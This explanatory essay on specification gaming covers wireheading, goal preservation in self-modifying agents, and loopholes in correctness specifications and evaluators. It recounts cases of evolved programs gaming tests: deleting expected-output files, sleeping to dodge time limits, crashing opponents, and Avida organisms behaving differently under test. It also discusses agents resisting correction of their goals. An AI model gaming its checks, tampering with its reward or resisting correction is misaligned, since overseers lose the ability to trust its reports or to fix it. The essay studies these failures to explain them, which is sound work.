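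Let uₜ be the agent's utility function at step t, and hₜ the history of everything it has done and observed up to and including that step. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, set how much less a later step counts than an earlier one, and let E stand for the expected value. An agent that judges by its **present utility function** gives an action the value

E[uₜ(hₜ) + γ · uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ² · uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …].

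An agent that judges each step by **the utility function it would have afterwards** gives it the value

E[uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γ · uₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ² · uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …].

The formulas differ only in the subscript of u. In the first it stays at t, so the agent applies the same standard to its entire future. In the second it moves forward, so an action that changes the standard also changes how the agent rates what follows.

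Suppose γ is 0.9 and good chess earns an average of 0.6 per step. Once the utility function always returns 1, the agent has no reason to play well, so suppose its moves then earn only 0.1 under the original function. The command takes effect after the current move.

| How the agent judges the future | Keep the goal | Type the command |
|---|---|---|
| By its present utility function | 6 | 1.5 |
| By the utility function it would have afterwards | 6 | 10 |
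| By its present utility function, but assuming that it will go on playing as before | 6 | 6 |

In the first row, typing the command is worth 0.6 for the current move and 0.9 for all the bad play that follows. The agent doesn't type it because it expects that doing so would win fewer games. In the second row, every step counts as 1, so the command is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Everitt and colleagues call an agent *hedonistic* if it judges by its later utility functions, and they prove that no option is better than this kind of change for such an agent.

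The third row describes the *ignorant* agent, which judges the future by its present utility function but doesn't understand that the command would change its behaviour. It therefore sees no difference between the options and might type the command by accident. To preserve its goal reliably, an agent needs both that standard and the ability to predict how a modification would change its actions.

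Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can safely be able to rewrite itself if it predicts how the changes would affect its later actions and judges the results by its current utility function. Every later version will choose actions that are as good, by the original utility function, as those the original version would have chosen. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, and the designer does not have to penalize self-modification.

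The proof assumes a perfectly rational agent that knows the consequences of every modification, and Everitt and colleagues describe relaxing this assumption as an important next step. The agent also preserves whatever goal it starts with, including a bad one, so it will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its utility function. An agent that is supposed to learn its values gradually may rewrite itself to stop learning.

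The proof also does not rule out the delusion box. If the chess agent's utility function is simply the reward it receives, the agent will preserve this function but may alter the chess program so that it reports a win after every move. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for this second kind of tampering, though the broader definition above covers both.

### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design named after the logician Kurt Gödel, builds the check on self-modification into the program. As Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes it, the initial program has one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also contains a set of axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what its designer knows about the environment, and the utility function. The machine works as follows:

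1. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the program, together with proofs about their effects.
2. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is and continuing to search.
3. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The machine does not always have to calculate the two utilities. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine will save more than the short time needed to install the change.

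The comparison in step 2 keeps the machine from simply adopting the first small improvement it finds. The value of continuing to search includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof that switching now is better accounts for all such rewrites, as well as any further changes the new program would make.

The same test applies to the utility function, which the machine can change only after proving that the change is better according to the current function. Replacing "win at chess" with "always return 1" would require a proof that the replacement leads to more wins, and no such proof exists if the axioms are true.

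To keep this protection, the machine must ignore even useful rewrites if it cannot prove they are useful. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, so even with unlimited computing power the machine could not identify every useful rewrite. A real machine would also miss those whose proofs are too long to find in time. Schmidhuber contrasts the design with earlier self-modifying systems, including Lenat's, that judge changes by experience. Coding agents of 2025 and 2026 named after the Gödel machine also test their changes instead of proving them useful.

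Proof does not make up for a poorly chosen utility function either. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using the delusion box. Schmidhuber gives a similar example, in which the greatest reward comes from repeating one pleasurable action forever, as fast as possible. The machine might then delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher, because running that software would slow it down.

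### Do agents protect their goals without being built to?

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will develop certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these is to protect their goals. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent chooses the actions that it expects to serve its present goal best.
2. Its future versions will act on whatever goals they have then.
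3. A version with a different goal would usually serve the present one less well.
4. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent changes to its goal.

In the talk, Omohundro illustrates this with an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious suggestion gave it the goal of burning books, its future actions would work against what it now values.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. A goal might refer to itself, for example by valuing the time during which the agent's stored utility function equals zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it expects never to need. An agent might also adopt a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off, and reveal this desire to its rivals so that they believe its threats. In all three cases, the agent still uses its present goal to decide to make the change.

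*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) rejects the argument, claiming that an agent that gives up a goal never fails to do what its current goals require. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She works towards her goal by painting on the first day, but does not press the button. She stops on the second day, when she no longer has the goal.

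A critic who uses this example in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she must keep that goal to get one. Replying to someone else in the same discussion, a defender of the paper argues that an agent can judge the future by its present goal and still regard a failure as irrelevant if it happens after the agent has lost that goal.

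The critic is right about an agent that wants the wall to be blue, because the wall stays unfinished whatever Marian wants on the second day. The defender describes a slightly different agent, one that wants never to fail at a goal while holding it. Since such an agent is possible, having a goal and acting rationally do not guarantee that an agent will preserve its goal. Goal preservation follows from judging the future by the present goal, which Everitt and colleagues' result also requires.

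The objection is less reassuring in practice. Its defender accepts that AI systems might protect their goals for other reasons. Another participant in the discussion points out that an agent that judged each moment by its goal at that moment would want to give itself very easy goals, just as the hedonistic agent would.

### Whether blind evolution can have this protection

Evolution mutates a scoring rule without first comparing the new rule with the old one. In the self-scoring population, the new rule then scores the program that carries it. The population therefore behaves like a hedonistic agent, even if none of its programs wants a higher score.

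Omohundro also argues that natural selection removes only the weaknesses that competitors are exploiting now, whereas a system that deliberately improves itself can look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. An evolving population cannot reject a scoring rule based on the effects it will have in ten generations.

Letting each parent's rule score its children, as an evolutionary equivalent of a present utility function, delays the problem by only one generation. The first child with an inflated rule gets a fair score from its parent's rule and reproduces if its behaviour is good enough. Its own rule then gives all its children a 1, and their rules do the same for the next generation. The Gödel machine avoids this because its proof must cover the later changes as well as the first. Scoring every generation with the founder's rule would remove the problem, but that rule would then be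 an ordinary fitness function that the programs cannot change.

Evolution has cruder ways of preserving a goal. The digital organisms that switched off their mutations would have kept any goals they had, along with all their other inherited traits. When copying depends on something outside the agents' control, selection can also remove harmful changes to a goal, as it can with evolved internal rewards. But it does this only after the changes have affected behaviour, and only if they reduce copying.

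Evolution could also produce agents that plan ahead and protect their own goals, but this would not fix the problem with self-scoring. Suppose one agent wants as many blue walls as possible and understands how copying works. It will give itself a score of 1, because more copies of it will paint more walls blue. An agent that wants red walls will do the same. Both goals can then persist, but the scores no longer favour either.

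## Why a program that never finishes can satisfy its specification

A program can satisfy its scoring rule without doing the task, even if it has no access to the rule. Many specifications constrain only the answer a program gives, so a program that never finishes satisfies them because it never gives a wrong answer. Logicians encountered this loophole decades ago while trying to prove that human-written programs were correct.

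### Promises that apply only at the end

In 1969, Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation

P {Q} R,

which means that if P is true before the program Q starts, then R will be true when Q finishes. For example, x = 3 {x := x + 1} x = 4 is a true statement about adding 1 to x. A program that satisfies a statement of this kind has *partial correctness*: if it finishes, its answer is right. *Total correctness* also requires it to finish.

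Now take the program "while true do nothing", which repeats an empty step for as long as true is true. Hoare's rule for loops is that if each pass through the body S keeps P true, then

P {while B do S} P and not B,

because the loop can end only when its condition B has become false. Here B is "true", and a body that does nothing keeps any P true. The rule therefore gives "P and not true" as the result, which is a contradiction. Another of Hoare's rules allows anyone to replace a result with whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. So

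P {while true do nothing} R

holds for every P and every R. The loop is a partially correct program for sorting a list, for predicting the weather and for making 2 + 2 equal 5. There is no mistake in the logic. A builder who promises that the roof will not leak once the house is finished can keep the promise by never finishing the house.

Hoare's own example, a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction, contains the same loophole. The program keeps the remainder in r and counts the subtractions in q. To divide 7 by 2, it reduces r from 7 to 5, 3 and then 1, and stops with q at 3. Hoare proves that when the program stops, x = r + y × q and r is less than y. The proof requires only that the inputs be non-negative whole numbers, so it also covers division by zero, where r would have to be less than zero. No non-negative whole number is less than zero, but the proof is still valid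 because it applies only if the program stops, and a program dividing 7 by 0 this way keeps subtracting 0 from 7 for ever.

A proof of total correctness must also show that the loop ends, usually by identifying a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall for ever. If y is at least 1, each pass reduces r by at least 1, and r cannot drop below zero, so the loop must end. If y is 0, the argument fails because r never falls, and the loop runs for ever.

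Specifying the output more strictly does not close this loophole. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input would rule out the sorting program that always returned an empty list, but the endless loop satisfies that requirement too. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) shows that this happens in practice, where model-written code passed a verifier with the help of an endless loop.

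According to Hoare, a program may also fail to terminate because it runs out of storage, exceeds a time limit or produces a number too large for the machine, and P {Q} R guarantees nothing in those cases either. Hoare thought it was probably better to prove this conditional kind of correctness and rely on the computer to give a warning when it had to abandon a program. That is sensible if a person reads the warning, but in an evolutionary run, software has to turn it into a score.

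### What must not happen and what must

Partial correctness and termination are examples of two more general kinds of requirement. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) defines a *safety property* as one which states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* as one which states that something must happen. Termination is a liveness property, while partial correctness is a safety property because it rules out stopping with a wrong answer.

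Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the second idea precise and restated the first. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property P then divides all possible runs into those that satisfy it and those that do not.

- **Safety.** If a run violates P, there is some point in the run after which no continuation could satisfy P. The damage has a date and is irreparable.
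- **Liveness.** Every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies P. However long the program has done nothing useful, it could still do the required thing later.

Alpern and Schneider attach Cicero's line "While there's life there's hope" to the second definition. They also prove that every property of this kind combines a safety property with a liveness property. Total correctness, for instance, is partial correctness plus termination.

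A test lasts a finite time, so it can show that a program has violated a safety property but never that it has violated a liveness property. The good event might have come after the test ended. Testers get around this by setting a deadline. "The program stops eventually" is a liveness property, but "the program stops within 10,000 steps" is a safety property, and a program still running at step 10,001 has violated it, whatever it does later.

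Without deadlines, doing nothing is often the easiest way to satisfy a list of safety properties. In Lamport's main example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. The first must never add to a full buffer, and the second must never take from an empty one. Two processes that never moved a message would meet both requirements.

### Two bank transfers that wait for each other

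A deadlock can satisfy a safety property in the same way, even when every process has started to work. Suppose account A holds £100 and account B holds £50. One transfer is to move £30 from A to B, and another £20 from B to A. To keep other transfers from interfering, each one locks the account it takes money from, then locks the account it pays into, and only then changes the balances. The following can happen:

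1. The first transfer locks A.
2. The second transfer locks B.
3. The first transfer waits for B.
4. The second transfer waits for A.

Each transfer is waiting for the other to release its lock, so neither can continue. The bank's rule is that transfers must not create or lose money, so the two accounts must always add up to £150. The total will stay at £150 for ever, even though the transfers should have left £90 in A and £60 in B.

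A stricter monitor that checked the total after every step would report an error in the working program and none in the deadlocked one. A working transfer takes £30 out of A before adding it to B, so the total is briefly £120. The usual fix is to check the total only when no account is locked. In the deadlocked program, some account is always locked, so the monitor would never check the total again.

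Deadlock freedom is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's classification, so the bank could add a rule against deadlock. That rule would still allow a program in which each transfer takes a lock, finds the other account locked, releases its own lock and tries again forever, or a program that never begins a transfer. To get the money moved, the bank needs to require that every requested transfer eventually takes place, which is a liveness property, or that it takes place by a deadline.

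A programmer can prevent the deadlock by making every transfer lock A before B, whichever way the money is going. The second transfer then waits for A without holding anything the first one needs. But the liveness property holds only if the computer eventually gives each transfer a turn. Lamport notes that a proof of safety can allow runs in which the computer always chooses the same process, but a proof of liveness has to exclude them.

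Deadlocks are also hard to find by testing, because they depend on timing. If the first transfer locks both accounts before the second one starts, both finish normally. An evolved program might pass every test on a lightly loaded machine and deadlock later on a busy one. Lamport warned that the steps of several processes can interleave in too many ways to test exhaustively, and that concurrent programs that had not been proved correct would probably suffer "occasional mysterious program failures".

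### How an evaluator scores a missing answer

In genetic programming, what matters is how the evaluator scores a program that returns nothing. Suppose it gives each candidate ten lists to sort, and compare four candidates:

- An honest program returns all ten lists, eight of them correctly sorted.
- A looping program never returns anything.
- A selective program returns the one list that was already in order and loops on the other nine.
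- A crashing program sorts the first two lists, then crashes on the third and takes the test run down with it, so that the last seven tests never start.

The evaluator could treat a missing answer as no error, treat it as a failure, or leave it out of the average.

| Program | Errors if missing answers count as no error | Errors if missing answers count as failures | Error rate if missing answers are left out |
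|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 2 | 2 of 10, or 20% |
| Looping | 0 | 10 | 0 of 0, undefined |
| Selective | 0 | 9 | 0 of 1, or 0% |
| Crashing | 0 | 8 | 0 of 2, or 0% |

The honest program ranks last under the first rule and first under the second. Under the third, it ranks below the selective and crashing programs. The looping program's error rate under this rule is 0 divided by 0, so its rank depends on how the code handles that result. In many languages, the result is a special value called "not a number", and checking whether it is greater or less than any ordinary number always returns false. A selection routine that discarded programs with an error rate greater than 20 per cent would therefore keep the looping program.

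Missing answers should count as failures here, but the evaluator can apply that rule only if it knows how many answers to expect. After the crash, the test log contains two passes and no failures, so an evaluator that counted only the failures in the log would give the crashing program a perfect score. The evaluator has to check each of the ten planned tests for a result.

The penalty for a missing answer must also be at least as large as the penalty for the worst answer a program could give. Suppose the evaluator counts misplaced items instead of failed lists and adds a penalty of five for a missing answer. A program that tries to sort a difficult list and leaves twelve items out of place would score better if it looped forever. Selection would then favour programs that attempt the easy lists and hang on the hard ones.

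Some evaluators deliberately score a wrong answer below no answer. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested language models using the scoring system of a software verification competition. The models read C programs and judged whether each would always stop. A correct "it stops" earned 2 points, and a correct "it may run for ever" earned 1 if it included a valid proof. "Unknown" earned 0. A model lost 16 points for wrongly reporting an endless loop and 32 for wrongly saying that a program would always stop.

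With these numbers, a tool that declares 100 programs safe and is right about 94 of them gets 188 − 192 = −4 points, less than a tool that answers "unknown" every time. GPT-4o, an older model used as a baseline, scored −5,145 when it answered each question once, so it also did worse than always answering "unknown".

The researchers then asked each model the same question ten times and recorded "unknown" unless all its definite answers agreed. For the model Qwen3-32B, this raised the share of unknowns from 2 to 23 per cent and the competition score from 225 to 2,895. But another measure of accuracy, which counts an unknown as a mistake, fell from 0.90 to 0.83 on the programs that stop.

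The competition's choice is reasonable because a false assurance that a program finishes can let an endless loop into working software. Evolving programs is different because selection can build on a candidate that sorts eight lists out of ten, but not on one that never answers.

### What a tester can know about stopping

It would be convenient to reject endless loops before running them. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can do this for all programs, a result known as the *halting problem*. The proof, in outline, is as follows:

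1. Suppose there is a procedure H that reads any program and always determines correctly whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. Write a program D that passes its input to H and then does the opposite. If H's answer is "stops", D loops for ever. If H's answer is "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Give D its own text. If H's answer is "stops", D loops, and if the answer is "runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such procedure exists.

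Checking whether a program stops within N steps is easier than checking whether it ever stops, because the tester can run it for N steps. If the program stops in that time, both questions are answered. If it doesn't, it may be in an endless loop or it may have needed one more step.

Choosing a very large N does not remove the doubt. The longest running time among programs of a given length that stop grows with length faster than any function a computer could calculate. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2016), in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited*, show that this function, known as the busy beaver, also describes how long one must wait for all but a given fraction of the stopping programs to finish. Calude and Stay (2008) get a more practical answer by assuming a computable probability distribution over running times, which lets them calculate how long to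 wait until the chance that a program will still stop falls below a chosen level, such as one in a thousand. This answer is only as reliable as the assumed distribution, and it applies to programs on average rather than to the one being tested.

A real computer has limited memory, so it is possible in principle to determine whether a program will ever finish. If a program receives no new input and returns to exactly the same state of memory and processor, it will repeat itself forever. Waiting for a repeated state catches short loops but is impractical in general, because even 64 bytes of memory have 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible states.

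The theorem also allows procedures that are right about most of the programs people care about. Sultan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 2,328 C programs, about a third of which could run for ever. On the accuracy measure above, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 for programs that stop and 0.97 for those that may not. It was much weaker at proving its verdicts. When it correctly identified a program that could run for ever, it supplied a proof that passed an automatic checker in only 41 per cent of cases. An evaluator could use such a model to flag suspicious candidates, but would usually have no verified proof that a flagged program could run for ever.

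### How often random programs stop

Genetic programming starts from random programs, so the share of them that stop affects how much trouble endless loops cause. Langdon and Poli (2005), in *On Turing complete T7 and MISC F-4 program fitness landscapes*, studied this on T7, a minimal computer designed for the purpose. It has seven instructions: one adds, four copy data, one jumps, and one jumps only if a condition holds. Given enough memory, these are enough for any computation. Langdon and Poli found that the fraction of programs that stop approaches zero as programs get longer. In a shorter account, *The Halting Probability in von Neumann Architectures* (2006), they call this fraction "vanishingly small".

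The fraction of programs of L instructions that stop is of the order of 1/√L. If it were exactly 1/√L, about 10 per cent of programs with 100 instructions would stop, 1 per cent of those with 10,000, and 0.1 per cent of those with a million. Programs that stop typically execute about √L instructions, or about 100 for a program of 10,000. Poli and Langdon (2006), in *Efficient Markov chain model of machine code program execution and halting*, obtained results for programs this long from a probabilistic model of execution, which closely fitted the results of actual runs.

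A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. A T7 program has no stop instruction and finishes only by running past its last line. Suppose each jump lands at a random place. After about √L steps, the program will probably return to a line it has already executed, for the same reason that shared birthdays are common in small groups, and from then on it is usually in a loop. Each jump before that has a chance of about 1/L of landing close enough to the end to run off it, so the chance of finishing within √L steps is about √L × 1/L = 1/√L.

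These figures apply to T7, not to programs in general. If "stop" instructions made up an eighth of the code in a long random program, most runs would end within a dozen steps. Bienvenu and colleagues note that it is easy to imagine a language in which most programs stop, or hang, for some trivial reason. On one type of Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes on a tape, most random programs end quickly because they fall off the end of the tape. For another broad class of languages, Bienvenu and colleagues prove that the share of programs that stop never settles to a fixed value as program length increases.

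Evolved programs are not random either. In *The Halting Problem in the Clear Light of Probability*, a 2012 letter to Communications of the ACM, Langdon notes that people and genetic programming both produce code full of repeated instructions that random programs lack. The 1/√L figure is therefore a guide to the first generation of a run on a machine like T7, while later generations depend on selection.

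How the scoring rule treats missing answers then matters a great deal. In a first generation of 1,000 such programs, each 10,000 instructions long, about 990 would never finish. If missing answers count as failures, nearly all the useful information comes from the remaining ten, so evolution starts slowly. If missing answers count as no error, the 990 programs have perfect scores from the start, and selection does not have to discover the loophole.

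### When running for ever is correct

Lamport's interest in liveness came from programs that were never supposed to finish. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), he recalls that earlier work had covered partial correctness and termination, but few multiprocess algorithms were meant to terminate, so he had to generalize both ideas. A web server, for example, waits for a request, answers it and goes back to waiting, and if it ever finishes, something has gone wrong.

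The right liveness property for a server is therefore that every request eventually gets an answer, not that the server terminates. Owicki and Lamport, in *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs*, stress that many liveness properties matter besides termination. A server fails this requirement if it runs forever without answering requests or shuts down after the first one. A server with no requests and a deadlocked one both sit and wait, so an evaluator cannot tell them apart by watching. The evaluator has to send a request and decide how long a reply may take, perhaps a second for a web page and several hours for a backup.

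Doing nothing can also be correct, and so can crashing. A burglar alarm that stays silent for ten years may be working perfectly. Hoare lists three things a computer might do when a sum exceeds the largest number it can represent: never complete the operation, return the largest number, or start again from zero. If the sum is a bank balance, the customer is better off with a program that fails than with one that resets the balance to zero and continues.

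The self-copying programs of earlier sections are the extreme case, since they reproduced through endless loops and had no other task. In a sorting program, the same kind of loop would be a degenerate solution. Identifying a degenerate solution therefore requires knowing the program's intended task as well as its behaviour.

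## Recorded cases of evolved programs that passed without doing the task

Evolved programs have exploited many of these loopholes in practice, and others their designers had not thought of. The main collection of cases is by Lehman and colleagues, who asked on their field's mailing lists for stories of surprising results. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, first in 2018 and then in a journal in 2020. The accounts come from the researchers involved, some about twenty years after the event.

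### Programs that returned nothing or slept

Several cases come from GenProg, a system that uses genetic programming to repair software. A user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, and GenProg evolves changes to the code until some version passes every test. A version's fitness is the number of tests it passes. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a first-hand account by one of GenProg's developers, describes what happened when the tests were weaker than they looked.

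In a trial at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, GenProg was supposed to repair a faulty sorting program. The version it evolved bypassed the sorting code and always returned an empty list, which is never out of order. According to Weimer, adding more tests produced a better repair.

In another early case, GenProg had to repair a security hole in how a small web server handled POST requests, which browsers use to send data such as a completed form. The repair also had to pass five tests of normal behaviour, such as fetching a page. The evolved repair removed support for POST requests altogether, which closed the hole and still passed the five tests. Adding a sixth test led to a high-quality repair.

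Researchers expected endless loops, so in one project they limited the processor time a program could use. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. The operating system sets a sleeping program aside until it is due to wake, so these programs used almost no processor time and never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

Weimer's group had set a limit to catch endless loops in the tests but not in the compiler, and loops appeared during compilation too. Some programs, such as language interpreters, help to compile themselves, so a bad edit can make compilation run forever.

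Weimer suggests asking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. For example, a program that prints nothing will pass a test that only checks that the output does not contain a certain error message.

### Damage to the tests

In a GenProg project on low-level machine code, the tests compared each program's output with a file of correct output. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the files of correct output when it ran. Because of how the researchers had written the comparison, the missing files gave that candidate and all its rivals perfect scores. Lehman and colleagues trace the incident to the work Schulte, Forrest and Weimer describe in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*.

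This was wireheading in the narrow sense, since the candidate changed what the tests measured against. It differs from H59, the EURISKO heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries, because the candidate gained no advantage over rivals that also had perfect scores. The run could fail even if selection didn't favour tampering, because once a single random edit had removed the files, the scores no longer distinguished good programs from bad ones.

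Other candidates disrupted the test system without gaining anything. Some requested memory in an endless loop. Linux responds to a memory shortage by killing processes, and sometimes it killed GenProg itself. Others sent developers so much email that Amazon, whose servers ran the experiments, warned the researchers that they looked like spammers.

### Crashed opponents and overflowing numbers

A program in a contest can also win by making its opponents crash. In 1997, students in an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose move encoding allowed very large coordinates. Networks that opened with an extremely distant move won many games because the opposing programs tried to enlarge their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which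 forfeited the match.

The distance needed to exhaust an opponent's memory is not very great. An opponent that stores every square of a board a million squares on each side must store 10¹² squares. At one byte per square, that is a terabyte, far more memory than a student's computer had in 1997. The task was to play well, but the score counted wins, including wins by forfeit. Lehman and colleagues do not mention any fix.

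In the same year, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Each aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once.

Feldt found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. It stored the force as a number with a maximum size, and larger numbers rolled over to zero. For instance, a counter that can hold values up to 65,535 may record 65,536 as 0. The evolved software applied so much force that the simulator sometimes recorded none, and a crushing stop was scored as a perfectly gentle one. Feldt later used the experience to develop ideas about using evolution to find software bugs.

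More recently, researchers at the University of Freiburg evolved an agent to play the Atari game Q\*bert, using the game's points as the score. In one solution, the agent lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The game awarded points for the enemy but, because of a fault, did not deduct a life, so the agent repeated this until the run reached its cap of 100,000 frames.

In another solution, the agent completed the first level in a way that made the platforms blink and the points accumulate while the game stayed on that level. This raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. It depended on a bug that the game's original developers did not know about; they had worked on a different version.

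### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study how digital organisms become robust to harmful mutations. Mutations that sped up copying would have confused the results, so Ofria tried to remove them. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

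Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. These organisms passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise. Some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying, but only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of looking slow in the test and could still benefit from the task afterwards.

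Repeating the test would have helped only partly. An organism that performs the task half the time has about a 0.1 per cent chance of looking slow in ten independent tests, but one that performs it a tenth of the time still has about a 35 per cent chance. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

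The test removed organisms that copied themselves quickly while being tested and left those that did not. This is enough to select for different behaviour inside and outside the test, without the organisms needing to understand that they are being tested. The case is a useful concrete example of Hubinger and colleagues' concern about systems that behave well only during training, although it involves no internal objective or planning.

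### Repairs that left another loophole

Ofria's first repair was not unusual in falling short. Simulated creatures and physical models provide further examples, all from Lehman and colleagues.

| Task and score | What evolved | Repair and result |
|---|---|---|
| Move across land, scored by average speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting | Karl Sims let each creature settle before measuring its speed |
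| Jump, scored by the greatest height of the centre of gravity | Some tall towers that never moved | Peter Krcah scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest |
| Jump, with Krcah's new score | Heavy blocks on a long pole, which fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air | None mentioned; the scores were almost ten times better than before |
| Crawl as a soft robot in a simulator that used longer time steps for smaller bodies | Tiny bodies that sank into the ground between steps, so that the simulator pushed them out and along | The researchers raised the minimum size, added damping and changed the time steps |
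| Arrange carbon atoms, scored by low energy in a physicists' model | All the atoms at the same point | The physicists banned this, the next result broke another physical law, and they left the project |
| Learn which objects are food, scored by eating food and avoiding poison | Networks that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating | The researchers randomized the order, which had always alternated |

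Judged by the numbers alone, the creature in Krcah's experiment would have seemed an excellent jumper. Krcah discovered the trick by watching it move. Spotting the problem in the carbon case depended on expert knowledge that the physicists had not put into the model, because nobody had thought to specify that two atoms cannot occupy the same place.

A suspicious result can also be genuine. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a standard logic problem, and it produced a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters expected to find a bug in the scoring, but the solution gave the right answer in every possible case. It was shorter because it used the order in which the software evaluated the rules.

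In another experiment, researchers looked for the fastest walk a six-legged robot could manage for each amount of time its feet spent on the ground. One evolved robot walked without using its feet, which the researchers had thought impossible, by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows. They considered this a valid solution.

### How much the anecdotes can establish

These cases are good evidence that evolution can exploit each kind of flaw, since one well-documented case is enough to show this. But we can't reliably estimate from them how often it happens, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising results and then published a selection that they call a "greatest hits" collection. They had no reason to include runs that ended in ordinary solutions.

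Estimating how common these cases are requires the total number of projects as well as the number of submissions. If each of the 90 submissions came from a different project, they would represent 9 per cent of 1,000 projects but only 0.09 per cent of 100,000. Some may also have had nothing to do with a faulty score, since the published anecdotes include legitimate solutions and parallels with biology.

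The record is also biased in the other direction, because researchers usually fix an exploit, rerun the experiment and publish only the successful version, leaving many cases unrecorded. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their stories that surprise is common. This may well be true, but their method cannot measure how common it is. They suggest a survey of practitioners as one way to find out.

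### Counting the wrong repairs

Automated program repair is better documented because researchers released full sets of results, including the unremarkable ones. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt et al., 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long et al., 2015) examined the code changes (patches) behind this result.

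In the study, a patch was *plausible* if the repaired program gave the right output for every input in the tests, and *correct* if it removed the defect. The study also examined patches from two related systems, AE and RSRepair. RSRepair searches at random instead of breeding candidates.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible | 110 | 44 | 27 |
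| Correct | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 of 105 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 105 |

Only about one GenProg patch in 80 was correct. RSRepair, which searches at random instead of breeding candidates, did little better, so breeding was not the cause. Any search that stops at the first candidate to pass the tests will usually return a wrong one if wrong candidates that pass are easier to find than right ones.

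**Faulty checking** explains the patches that were not even plausible. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited with a success code, not whether the image was correct. As a result, 137 of the 155 libtiff patches that GenProg accepted gave wrong output.

The script that ran the tests for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of the language. A bad patch could therefore make the script report success even though a test had failed.

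GenProg's test software could also count a crash as success. When a program ends on a Unix system, it leaves behind a status number. If the program ended normally, this number is 256 times its exit code, so an exit code of 1, which means failure, gives 256. If the system kills the program because of a segmentation fault, a common memory error, the number is typically 11. The test software discarded the number's lowest eight bits, which divides it by 256 and drops the remainder. An ordinary failure therefore became 1, but the crash became 0, the code for success. Weimer had already described a GenProg "repair" that passed by always crashing in this way.

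Most of the patches that passed the tests but were wrong deleted functionality. Often, one test triggered a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature satisfied all the tests. Human programmers can work with such tests because they know that users want the feature. Some patches left programs unable to do ordinary jobs, such as decompressing non-empty files. One patch removed a faulty safety check from libtiff and brought back an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code.

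Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that only removes functionality, to find out whether the more complex systems did anything beyond deletion. It can delete a line or block of code, make a condition always true or always false, or make a function return early. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

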